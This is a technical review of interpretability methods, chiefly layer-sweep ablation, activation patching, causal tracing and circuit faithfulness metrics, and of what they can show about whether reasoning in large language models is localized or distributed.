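# Is Reasoning Localized or Distributed in Large Language Models? What Layer-Sweep Perturbation Experiments Can and Cannot Show

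## Layers, reasoning and the meanings of "located"

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Almost all of these models are decoder-only transformers, which pass each token through a stack of similar processing steps called layers and turn the output of the last layer into a prediction. Small research models have a dozen layers, and large ones have eighty or more. Large language models can solve word problems and draw conclusions from premises, and researchers want to know whether this reasoning happens in a few layers or is spread across the whole stack.

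To find where an ability is located, researchers usually delete a layer, damage it, or replace its state with one from another run, then record which abilities get worse. Repeating this at every layer gives a layer sweep, a curve of performance loss against depth. The method requires access to a model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from downloadable open-weight models with about 1 to 70 billion parameters. The results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

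### A running sum

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions. The feed-forward part, or MLP, transforms the information at each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running vector at that position, the residual stream. In the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, simplified a little, the rule is

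h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector that arrives at layer l, a(l) is the attention output and m(l) is the MLP output. Attention takes a rescaled copy of h(l) as input, and the MLP usually takes a rescaled copy of h(l) + a(l). The starting vector h(0) is the embedding, a learned vector for the token. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an output matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. It then converts the scores into probabilities.

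When the rule is applied from bottom to top, the final vector is the sum of the embedding, every a and every m. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it.

The sum explains why a model can lose a layer and still run. Skipping layer s means setting h(s+1) equal to h(s), so that a(s) and m(s) drop out of the total. The next layer still receives a vector of the usual width that contains everything the earlier layers added. If each layer replaced its input instead of adding to it, the next layer would receive an input in a format that did not occur in training. Skipping a layer still gives every later layer a somewhat different input, which changes what those layers add to the sum. This change can be harmless or ruinous.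 In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that the models they tested mostly tolerated the loss of a middle layer, but deleting the first layer ruined the performance of all of them. Because the architecture allows a model to keep running after a deletion, the fact that it still runs does not prove that the missing layer did nothing.

Because each layer adds its output to a running sum, whatever layer 2 adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention part) and some MLP neurons do this. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) points out that a head many layers later can otherwise still read the information, even from another token position.

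*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) looked for such long-range links in the weights of real models by measuring how well the directions one head writes to match the directions a later head reads from. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, the strongly matched pairs were a median of five layers apart, compared with four for all possible pairs. Heads in the first layer matched well with heads in the last two. The tendency towards longer distances is modest, and a match in the weights shows only that a link is possible, not that the model uses it on a given text. Still, it is a reason not to assume that neighbouring layers on a damage curve work together.

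### One forward pass or hundreds

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". This is a two-hop question because answering it takes two lookups, from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon, the bridge entity, to Yoko Ono. The prompt doesn't mention Lennon, so a model that immediately continues with "Yoko Ono" has either represented Lennon internally or reached Ono by a shortcut.

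A forward pass, which is one run through all the layers, is like a grid whose columns are the prompt's eight words (counting one token per word) and whose rows are the layers. Each column passes its contents up, and attention brings in information from columns further left, so within one pass information can travel only up or to the right. The "Imagine" column has "performer of" to its left and can come to represent Lennon. If that happens at layer 20, only the layers above 20 can look up his spouse, so the lookup can't use a fact stored in layer 10.

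Biran and colleagues tested this account on questions that a model got wrong even though it answered each hop correctly when asked separately. They copied a state from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the pass continue. For 32% to 66% of these questions, depending on the model and the token position, at least one of the many pairs of layers they tried gave the right answer. These figures are upper bounds because a single success was enough to count, but they fit the idea that the models had run out of layers.

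Written chain of thought removes the limit. Once the model has written "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", the name enters the next pass as ordinary input at the bottom of the grid, and every layer can work on it again. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes this as the only route from late layers back to early ones in a standard transformer. The paper defines opaque serial depth as the longest chain of elementary operations that a model can carry out between two readable tokens. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, it calculates an upper bound of 11,322 + 20 · log2(T), where T is the length of the text in tokens. Doubling the text adds only 20 operations to this bound, because depth depends mainly on the number of layers.

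Estimates of how much reasoning a model can do in a single pass have kept changing. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) found substantial evidence for the first hop but only moderate evidence for the second. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) ruled out memorized answers by training models on invented facts. Those models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

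Larger models have since improved. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) measured accuracy on two-hop questions without chain of thought at 9.7% for the older GPT-4, 31% for Claude Opus 4 and 60% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini scored 46% before Greenblatt added filler, a meaningless count from 1 to 300, after the question. Filler adds columns to the grid but no rows, so extra parallel work evidently helps too.

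Smaller models can barely answer two-hop questions in one pass. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models trained from scratch and tested on about the simplest two-hop question possible, which asks for a birth year that the model must reach through an intermediate person. Only the models with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens reached about 50%, and their advantage over guessing mostly vanished after 500 tokens of unrelated text. Many perturbation experiments use models of roughly this size, whose ability to answer such questions is weak and therefore easy to disrupt.

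A sweep also measures something different when the model runs many passes instead of one. Removing layer 20 while a model answers the Imagine question disturbs one pass per answer token. Removing it while the model writes a 200-token solution disturbs 200 passes, and an early error is fed into all the later ones. A low score in the second case is therefore weak evidence about which step of the reasoning depended on layer 20.

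### The tasks that stand for reasoning

GSM8K, the most common test in these experiments, is a set of grade-school math word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. MATH500 is a set of 500 harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Models normally solve both by writing out a chain of thought, and the experimenter checks the final answer. The resulting score is easy to understand, but a low one is hard to trace to a cause, since a damaged model may have set the problem up wrongly, multiplied wrongly, or lost the ability to write a coherent paragraph.

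Two-hop questions allow a more precise diagnosis because the experimenter knows the intermediate result and can look for it inside the model. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the intermediate result is John Lennon. However, a model may skip this step and link the song directly to Yoko Ono, because the two names often occur together. Biran and colleagues therefore dropped a question if the model still answered it correctly with either part missing, for example if it answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is".

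Symbolic deduction tasks depend even less on memory. The prompt gives facts and rules, often with made-up words (every blick is a dorn, Sam is a blick), and the model has to work out what follows. Stored knowledge doesn't help, so failures come more from errors in applying the rules. However, these puzzles don't much resemble the text that models are trained on.

### Reading a state without changing it

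Researchers use two common tools to observe a model's states without changing them. A probe is a small classifier trained on the states at one layer to predict some property, for instance whether the vector at "Imagine" encodes a singer or a painter. The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the model's own output step to the stream at a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. If "John" gets the highest score at layer 15, the state there already points to that word.

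Probes and the logit lens can give different results. Lad and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. The probes were most accurate in the middle layers, where the next-token prediction from the logit lens was still far from settled. The logit lens misses information that a state holds in a form the output matrix does not translate. Probes can err in the other direction by detecting information that no later layer uses.

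Biran and colleagues preferred a third tool, Patchscopes, which copies a state into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe it. Patchscopes does not alter the original run, and it revealed entities at early layers where the logit lens did not.

### What "located" can mean

Even for the Imagine question, "where does the model find Ono?" has several correct answers. Biran and colleagues studied questions that Llama 2 13B, a 40-layer model, answered correctly. Where Patchscopes could recover the bridge entity at the position of "Imagine", it first did so at layer 7.7 on average. The final answer became readable at the last position, "is", at layer 16.9. Each location combines a depth and a token position, and a sweep that alters a whole layer at all positions would not distinguish between those positions.

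The same study also examined which components push the answer towards the output. An MLP's output ranked the right token first in 68.5% of cases, and an attention sublayer's output did so in 28.8%. For the MLPs, this first happened around layer 33. The second hop can therefore be placed at layer 17, where the name becomes readable, or around layer 33, where MLPs start to promote it. Anyone who claims a location for the hop has to specify which they mean.

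A model also doesn't necessarily use the information that can be read from its layers. In Pythia 6.9B, another open-weight model, Patchscopes recovered the bridge entity at the first position in 75% of the questions that the model answered correctly and 78% of those it got wrong, so the entity's availability there doesn't explain why the model succeeded on some questions and failed on others. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a recurring finding that models retrieve the bridge entity but their higher layers often fail to use it.

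Showing that the model uses a piece of information requires an intervention. Biran and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the "Imagine" position, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the answer changed. They report critical information passing between the two positions in 78% to 97% of correctly answered cases. But that count also includes cases where a reading tool only found the bridge entity at the last position, so the share with proof of use may be smaller.

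A component is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, which ablation tests by removing the component's contribution. It is sufficient if restoring it alone brings the behaviour back, which activation patching tests by copying a state from one run into another. Suppose two heads each carry "Lennon" to the last position. Either one is sufficient and neither is necessary, so removing them one at a time has no effect on the behaviour. The first layer is necessary for every behaviour, but that doesn't show that reasoning takes place there.

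A group of components can also be necessary even when its members look dispensable individually. Wang disabled a group of 30 heads in GPT-2 small and removed 94.7% of the model's gain from copying a repeated random sequence. The five heads in that group already known for copying accounted for 60.8%. The other members had almost no effect individually, and disabling random groups of the same size, spread over the same layers, removed a median of 1.9%. Copying is very different from reasoning, and GPT-2 small is a tiny model, but a sweep that disturbs one component at a time could not have found the full group.

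### Circuits or gradual refinement

There are two competing pictures of the transformer that could explain such results. In the first, a model contains circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the network that is responsible for a given behaviour, which means a few connected heads and MLPs. The classic example is the heads that copy repeated sequences, and researchers have traced other circuits by hand. For the Imagine question, the circuit picture suggests that a few MLPs supply Lennon, some heads carry the result to the last position, and further MLPs supply Ono. Disabling any part of this circuit should ruin the answer but leave most other abilities intact.

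On the second picture, each layer moves the state slightly closer to a good prediction, and many layers do overlapping work. If one layer is removed, others compensate, partly because later components can change their output to offset the loss (self-repair). Lad and colleagues cite this redundancy as evidence for the picture, along with their finding that models keep 72% to 95% of their top predictions when a layer is deleted or two neighbouring layers are swapped. Csordás and colleagues add that the second half of Llama 3.1 70B seems mainly to adjust the probabilities of the current token. On this picture, the representation of Lennon would form over a series of layers, with no single layer decisive, and erasing it would require damage to many of them.

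Circuit studies usually start from a narrow behaviour with a known right answer, while much of the evidence for refinement comes from averages over ordinary text, where most next tokens need no reasoning. Both accounts may well be true of the same model. Lad and colleagues themselves propose stages, in which early layers assemble words and names, middle layers build features, and late layers turn those features into a prediction and sharpen it.

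Gradual refinement and a circuit are hard to distinguish using sweeps alone. Gradual refinement would produce a flat damage curve, but so would a circuit with a backup. A sharp drop in performance at one layer suggests a circuit, but it could equally come from a layer that does a routine job for every kind of text.

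## Restoring one internal state at a time: how activation patching works

Deleting a layer removes everything it does, including routine work needed for any text. Activation patching makes a narrower change by replacing one internal state with the state the same model computed on a slightly different prompt. Whatever the two prompts share stays in place.

### Three runs and one number

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the method with two prompts. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which calls for "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which calls for "Rome". The experiment takes three forward passes:

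1. Run the clean prompt and store the internal states.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one state, such as the output of one MLP at one token position, with the stored clean state. The later layers then compute as usual on the altered input.

The experimenter measures how far the third run has moved from Rome towards Paris. A common measure is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". To compare patches, researchers turn it into a fraction:

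recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. Recovery is then (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75. A logit difference is the logarithm of the odds between two answers, so the odds are about 55 to 1 for Paris in the clean run, 7 to 1 for Rome in the corrupted run and 12 to 1 for Paris in the patched run. A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Recovery can also be above 1 if the patch overshoots, or below 0 if it makes the answer worse.

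A layer sweep repeats the third run for each layer and plots recovery against depth. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the same fraction to study how models count letters, and patches layer outputs, single heads and MLPs at every token position. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which examines why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, checks its code with a run that replaces nothing and so has to reproduce the unpatched probability exactly.

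The choice of corrupted prompt determines what a sweep can find. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) start with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" traces how the model processes the landmark, while pairing it with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" traces how it processes the language. A component that does the same thing on both prompts, such as preparing the model to name a place, has nearly the same state in both runs, so replacing that state has no effect, even though the answer may depend on the component. This is one reason patching tends to produce short lists of components, which cover only what differs between the two prompts.

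### Restoring and damaging give different answers

The experimenter can also copy a state in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean run, to see whether the answer breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and it tests whether the clean state is necessary for the answer. They call the restoring version denoising, which tests whether the state is sufficient.

The two tests can disagree completely. Take two invented components, A and B, that feed the answer:

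| | Restore A in the corrupted run | Damage A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either A or B is enough | The answer returns | Nothing changes |
| A and B are both needed | Nothing changes | The answer is lost |

If either of two components, A and B, is enough to produce the answer, restoring A alone recovers it, but damaging A has no effect because B still works. If both are needed, damaging A destroys the answer, but restoring A alone doesn't recover it because B is still corrupted. A sweep that only damages components would therefore miss both in the first case, and a sweep that only restores them would miss both in the second.

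A null result is therefore easy to misread. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts patching for non-experts, says that if the output doesn't change, the relevant information "was encoded elsewhere". That is wrong when A and B are both needed, because A does carry relevant information. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports this problem in a real model that compares numbers. Restoring a single head in layer 14 had almost no effect while the rest of the residual stream was corrupted. The researchers therefore restored the stream from layer 13 together with each head, and compared the result with restoring the stream alone.

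To detect such dependence directly, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, propose measuring four combinations. Let Y be the score, with A's state first and B's second:

T = Y(damaged, damaged) − Y(damaged, clean) − Y(clean, damaged) + Y(clean, clean)

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If both components are needed, T is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. If either is enough, T is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. If each contributes half of the score, T is 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 0, and the effect of patching one component doesn't depend on the other. Ordinary patching of one component at a time doesn't provide all four numbers. When A comes before B, changing A normally changes B as well, so the experimenter has to hold B's output fixed.

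Kadu and colleagues tried this in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In the known circuit, Name Mover heads write the name that occurs only once, and S-Inhibition heads steer the Name Movers' attention away from the name that occurs twice. When the researchers changed an S-Inhibition head, the effect of a Name Mover's output shifted by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, though the largest shift within a run was typically 17.4%. The two heads' outputs therefore add up almost independently. But the researchers held the Name Mover's output fixed, so the result leaves out the main way S-Inhibition heads are supposed to influence Name Movers.

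Patching one component at a time can miss more as the number of components grows. Kadu and colleagues considered an idealised case in which components influence each other linearly and the score is a cubic polynomial of their outputs. With two components, the polynomial has 10 coefficients and single patches fix only 7 combinations of them, leaving 30% of the degrees of freedom undetermined. With five components, single patches fix 16 combinations of 56 coefficients, leaving 71.4% undetermined. The results were less extreme in trained models. In 185 runs on three models of up to 9 billion parameters, single patches always had some sensitivity to these interactions, but in 171 of the runs joint patching made the expected interaction more than ten times as visible.

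Even a clear effect from one patch can combine a component's own effect with its interaction with the rest of the model. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) proves that damaging a component measures the sum of the two, so the interaction can inflate or shrink the result. The interaction is small when the two prompts are very similar, such as a pair that differs only in a singular or plural word. On a gender-bias dataset with less similar prompts, component rankings with and without the interaction had a correlation of only 0.603.

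### Why restoring a whole layer always works

Replacing the entire residual stream entering a layer, at every token position, with the clean stream always gives a recovery of 1. Suppose we do this at layer 10. That layer computes its attention and MLP outputs only from the stream it receives, so it produces exactly what it produced in the clean run and passes the clean stream to layer 11. The same holds for every later layer, up to the output. A sweep of such replacements therefore gives the same result at every layer of any model, even a layer that contributes nothing to the task.

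Restoring one token position at a time gives a more informative curve, although its ends are also fixed. If the prompts differ only in the name of the landmark, restoring the name's positions at the bottom of the stack turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one, so recovery is 1. At the top, the model computes its prediction from the last position only, so restoring the name's positions has no effect and recovery is 0. For the last position, recovery instead rises from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Between these fixed ends, the curves show the depth at which the information moves from the name's positions to the last position.

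*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) shows both patterns in one model. The researchers gave the model options with names and descriptions, and swapped the names in the corrupted prompt. Restoring the name tokens gave a recovery of 0.93 at layer 12, 0.56 at layer 16, 0.17 at layer 20 and roughly zero at layer 24. Restoring the option markers, names and descriptions together gave at least 0.86 at every layer, so that curve alone would not show that the information moves.

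Activation patching can show where information is present without showing where the model computed it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama had to add a number of days to a weekday. Patching showed that the answer was present at the last token position by layer 18, but the model could have computed it there or copied it from another position. The researchers therefore traced each input separately. The number reached the last position at layer 15, and the starting day arrived later, shortly before the answer appeared, which suggests that the model computed the answer there.

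Restoring a state also restores the effects of the earlier computations that produced it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". Restoring the neuron is enough to bring the answer back, because its clean output already reflects what the head copied. Restoring only the head has no effect, even though damaging it breaks the answer. High recovery at one late component is therefore compatible with a long chain of necessary steps before it. Path patching can separate these steps by sending the replaced state to only one later component while the others still receive the original.

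### Causal tracing and its windows of layers

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing, an early form of activation patching, to find where models recall facts. They mainly studied GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they created the corrupted run by adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", with a spread three times that of normal embeddings. Across 1,000 factual prompts that the model completed correctly without the noise, this cut the average probability of the right answer from 27% to 8.5%.

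They then restored one residual state at a time. Restoring states near the output at the prompt's last token had a large effect, as expected. Restoring states in the middle layers at the subject's last token also had a large effect, which was a surprise. At layer 15, restoring the state there raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points, a recovery of about 0.47.

To find out which part of the layer was responsible, Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single output of either kind generally had a negligible effect, which suggested to them that the information accumulates over several layers. They therefore restored outputs from ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The well-known finding that middle MLPs recall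 facts is therefore based on restoring groups of MLPs.

Zhang and Nanda later compared these windows with single layers in the same model. They restored each MLP separately and added up the effects of neighbouring layers. Restoring the layers jointly gave a peak 1.40 times as high as the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The single-layer curve had only a weak peak at layer 15. Zhang and Nanda suggest that a window may keep corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers, or that the layers may together do something that none can do alone. In either case, the peak measures the effect of restoring the whole window, so it can't be attributed to the layer at the centre.

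Another experiment gives better support for the role of the MLPs. Meng and colleagues restored a residual state while freezing the later MLPs at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring higher layers still worked. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such change. So the clean state of an early layer needs the middle MLPs in order to influence the answer. They also conjecture that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact, with no special role for any one layer, and this makes the famous localization result look rather distributed. (Whether tracing identifies the best layers to edit is a separate question, and later results suggest that it doesn't.)

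The average also hides variation between facts. To recall where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the model relied on the word "Mitsubishi", and restoring "Electric" did little. Still, the general pattern also appeared in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion).

### Noise or a real prompt

Adding noise is convenient because it requires no second prompt, but it gives the model inputs that did not occur in training. Zhang and Nanda repeated the factual recall experiment with noise and with real alternative subjects, such as the Colosseum in place of the Eiffel Tower. The clear peak that noise produced around layer 16 almost vanished with real subjects. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on window size.

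The indirect object task offers a possible explanation. On clean prompts, the Name Mover heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the attention pattern stayed intact and the names exchanged roles. When they added noise instead, attention split almost evenly between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads then gave a recovery of 1.04 after the replacement but only 0.49 after noise, probably because noise had also damaged other inputs to the Name Movers. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, replacement gave a sharper peak than noise, so noise doesn't always exaggerate localization.

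The choice of which word to change also affects the result. Zhang and Nanda found at most one of the three Name Mover heads when they changed only the second "John", but almost every version of the method found all three when they changed the two names in the opening clause. They recommend using real replacement words where possible and trying several choices of which word to replace. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest exploring with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, and confirming a circuit with prompts that vary everything it is supposed to handle.

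### What the measure can hide

Accuracy is a poor measure for finding components, because it changes only when the model's top answer changes. If five heads each contribute a fifth of what is needed, restoring any one of them may leave accuracy at zero. Restoring the last head when the other four already work corrects the answer, so that head can seem solely responsible.

Probability is continuous, but it doesn't change in proportion to a token's score. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that adding 2 to the score can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads in the indirect object task, and Zhang and Nanda missed one of them when they measured probability. In the corrupted run, the right name had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could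 lower it by more than that, and their threshold for detecting a head was a drop of 0.027. The logit difference has no such lower limit, and they found both heads when they used it.

Both papers prefer the logit difference, but it can rise even when a patch restores nothing. In the corrupted run of the Paris example, the model scores Rome above Paris, with a logit difference of −2. A patch that carries no information about Paris, but damages the model until it scores both cities equally, would raise the logit difference to 0 and give a recovery of (0 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.33. To catch this, Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the scores of the two answers separately. If the score for Rome fell and the score for Paris didn't rise, the patch probably restored nothing.

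### Patching a single direction

Some researchers replace only part of a state. They pick a direction in the space of possible states and copy the clean run's value along it. This could show which feature a component represents, but Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that this kind of patching can produce the expected answer through a route the model never uses.

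They demonstrate this with a tiny network. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and calculates its output as 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output is always x, and it comes entirely from the third value. The first value varies without affecting the output, and the second is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

If we now run the network on 1 and patch in the state from 5 along the direction that combines the first and second values equally, the hidden state (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to have copied the input, but it didn't change the third value, which carries the input to the output. Instead, it added part of the difference in the first value to the second, activating it.

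In GPT-2 small, at least three quarters of the dimensions inside an MLP have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues searched the MLP in layer 8 for a direction that would make the model choose the wrong name in the indirect object task. Patching the direction they found reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP increased it by 8%. This is odd, because the direction is only part of the MLP. After they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output ignores, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same test, with the reduction falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Researchers can run this test on any direction inside an MLP.

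Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push states outside the range the model normally produces, but that this can be harmless. To tell harmless cases from misleading ones, Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four models of up to 7 billion parameters in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026). These pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the researchers knew that any patch that relied on one had succeeded for the wrong reason.

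When Liu and Chen trained a search for effective directions on a pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes ran mainly through the more visible kinds of planted pathway. Two common measures of how unusual the patched state looked were worse than chance at identifying which successes on this task used the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen got much better results by rerunning each patched prompt while keeping later neurons within the range they show on ordinary prompts with the same answer, then checking whether the patch still worked. This test fails when each neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is abnormal.

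In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside their usual range. The share was about 30% in one Qwen2.5-7B experiment, where the search had to avoid the direction that carries the genuine signal. The illusion seems rare in ordinary use, but a search that optimizes only for the right output can find it.

### Testing a whole circuit

Patching one component at a time produces a list of candidates, and researchers then have to test the candidates together. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives the usual formula for faithfulness, which measures how much of the model's performance a circuit C can produce without the rest of the model:

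faithfulness = (C − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

"C" is the score when only the circuit works normally, and "nothing" is the score when the researchers ablate every component. Faithfulness is the recovery formula applied to a set of components, and a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. A second test removes the circuit and keeps everything else, which should make the score fall to "nothing".

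The second test matters because sometimes either A or B is enough on its own. A circuit containing only A would then be perfectly faithful, yet the model would do just as well without it because B remains. Real models have such backups, partly because of self-repair. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore reports a separate measure, "kill", of how much the model's performance drops when the circuit is damaged.

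Faithfulness scores also depend on how researchers remove the components outside the circuit. The researchers who found the indirect object circuit reported a score of 87% when they replaced each outside component's output with its average over similar prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways. Scores fell when they used states from individual prompts instead of averages, and fell again when they ablated at every token position. Scores rose when they cut individual connections instead of whole components. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Results also varied widely between prompts, so a good average can hide many prompts on which the circuit doesn't behave like the model.

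Miller and colleagues argue that the type of ablation is part of the definition of the task. They examined a small transformer, compiled from a program, that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character. Setting that connection to zero destroys information the program needs, so the connection belongs to the circuit. Replacing its state with one from another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every text, so the connection seems irrelevant. Three automatic search methods appeared to make mistakes when the researchers judged them against the circuit defined by zeroing, but all three were perfect when judged against the circuit defined by replacement.

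For the indirect object task, the choice between zeroing components and averaging their activations over similar sentences depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. With zeroing, the circuit would also include the components that determine that a name should come next. Averaging preserves that information, so it isolates the choice between Mary and John.

More recent work suggests that a single score isn't a reliable way to choose between circuits either. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size found by the same search method for the same task. The circuit with the higher faithfulness score sometimes behaved worse on new prompts, and the type of ablation affected which circuit scored higher. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, addresses this problem by reporting six kinds of test and several types of ablation, including whether a search finds the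 same circuit again on different samples of prompts. As a control, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each circuit with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. All 75 of its circuits beat every random set, which is an easy test to pass, though a meaningless circuit would fail it.

A strong result can hold across different methods. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. The researchers disabled the attention heads they thought were responsible by replacing their outputs with zeros, averages or outputs from ordinary addition prompts. With each method, accuracy on the altered sums fell to 0% and the model gave the ordinary sum in 100% of cases.

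## Reasoning circuits found by patching

Patching works best with two prompts that differ in one respect and an answer that fits in one token. Reasoning rarely takes that form, so researchers have looked for reasoning circuits in tasks that do, such as short proofs, syllogisms and sums. Of these tasks, the one in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) is closest to ordinary written reasoning. They had models write multi-step proofs in a rigid format and patched the points where a proof is most likely to go wrong.

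### Three decisions in a written proof

Each prompt contains a few worked examples, followed by facts and rules about single letters, such as "O is true" and "If O then U". At every step the model lists the letters known to be true, picks one or more of them as premises, names a rule and derives a new letter. Most tokens in such a proof are easy to predict. The models' predictions were least certain at the points where they had to pick a premise, decide whether to stop picking premises, or choose a rule.

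For each decision, Nguyen and colleagues made pairs of prompts with the same length and format but a different correct token:

- To change the premise, they replaced a fact that the proof uses and updated the list of known letters to match.
- To change the stopping point, they rewrote the conditions of two rules, so that a step that had needed one premise now needed two.
- To change the rule, they moved the content of the required rule to a different rule number. In a second version, they changed the premise that the model had just picked.

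They then restored attention heads one at a time at two positions. Heads that had an effect at the token just before the decision counted as decision heads, and heads that had an effect at the altered fact or rule counted as reading heads.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers with 32 heads each. Its strongest decision heads for matching rule conditions, which determines when to stop, were in layers 13 and 14. The strongest for choosing a rule were in layers 17 and 28, and the strongest for choosing a premise were in layers 18 and 30. The model writes the premise before the rule, so the depth of the heads doesn't follow the order of the text. It doesn't need to, because the model makes each decision in a separate forward pass.

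For rule selection, restoring one head recovered more than 30% of the logit difference. Restoring the top 30 heads, about 3% of the model's 1,024, recovered nearly all of the difference for premise and rule selection, and roughly 60% to 85% for stopping. Nguyen and colleagues found the same trend in the other models they tested and in proofs written in ordinary sentences, although these proofs followed the same sequence of steps.

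Some of this recovery is built into the method. The token just before the decision is the same in both prompts, so any difference in the model's state there must come from attention. Restoring all 1,024 heads at that position would therefore give a recovery of 1 in any model. The finding is that restoring only 30 heads gives nearly full recovery.

### The heads that read the premises

Reading heads were in earlier layers than decision heads, and their contribution was much more spread out. Restoring the top reading heads recovered far less of the logit difference, and corrupting them did less harm. The exception was the heads that read the premise the model had just picked. The top reading heads were also less stable. When Nguyen and colleagues changed the wording of the proofs, the overlap in top heads was mostly 80% to 100% for choosing premises and rules, but for most reading roles it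 fell to roughly 40% to 70% as they included more heads.

They explain the weak effect by saying that many heads carry the same information, so others make up for the loss of a few. The method may also contribute. At an altered fact, the tokens differ between the two prompts, so a restored head adds its clean output to a stream that still contains the wrong letter. Recovery could then be low even without backup heads.

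Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the heads matter for whole proofs by setting the heads' outputs to zero while the model read the prompt and wrote the proof. They used smaller sets of heads than in the patching test, with five reading heads and five decision heads per decision (eight of each in phi-4). The table gives the percentage of proof steps that were still correct.

| Heads disabled | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | phi-4 |
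|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise selection | 25.4 | 42.3 | 15.5 | 36.3 |
| Stopping | 1.2 | 32.6 | 6.2 | 60.5 |
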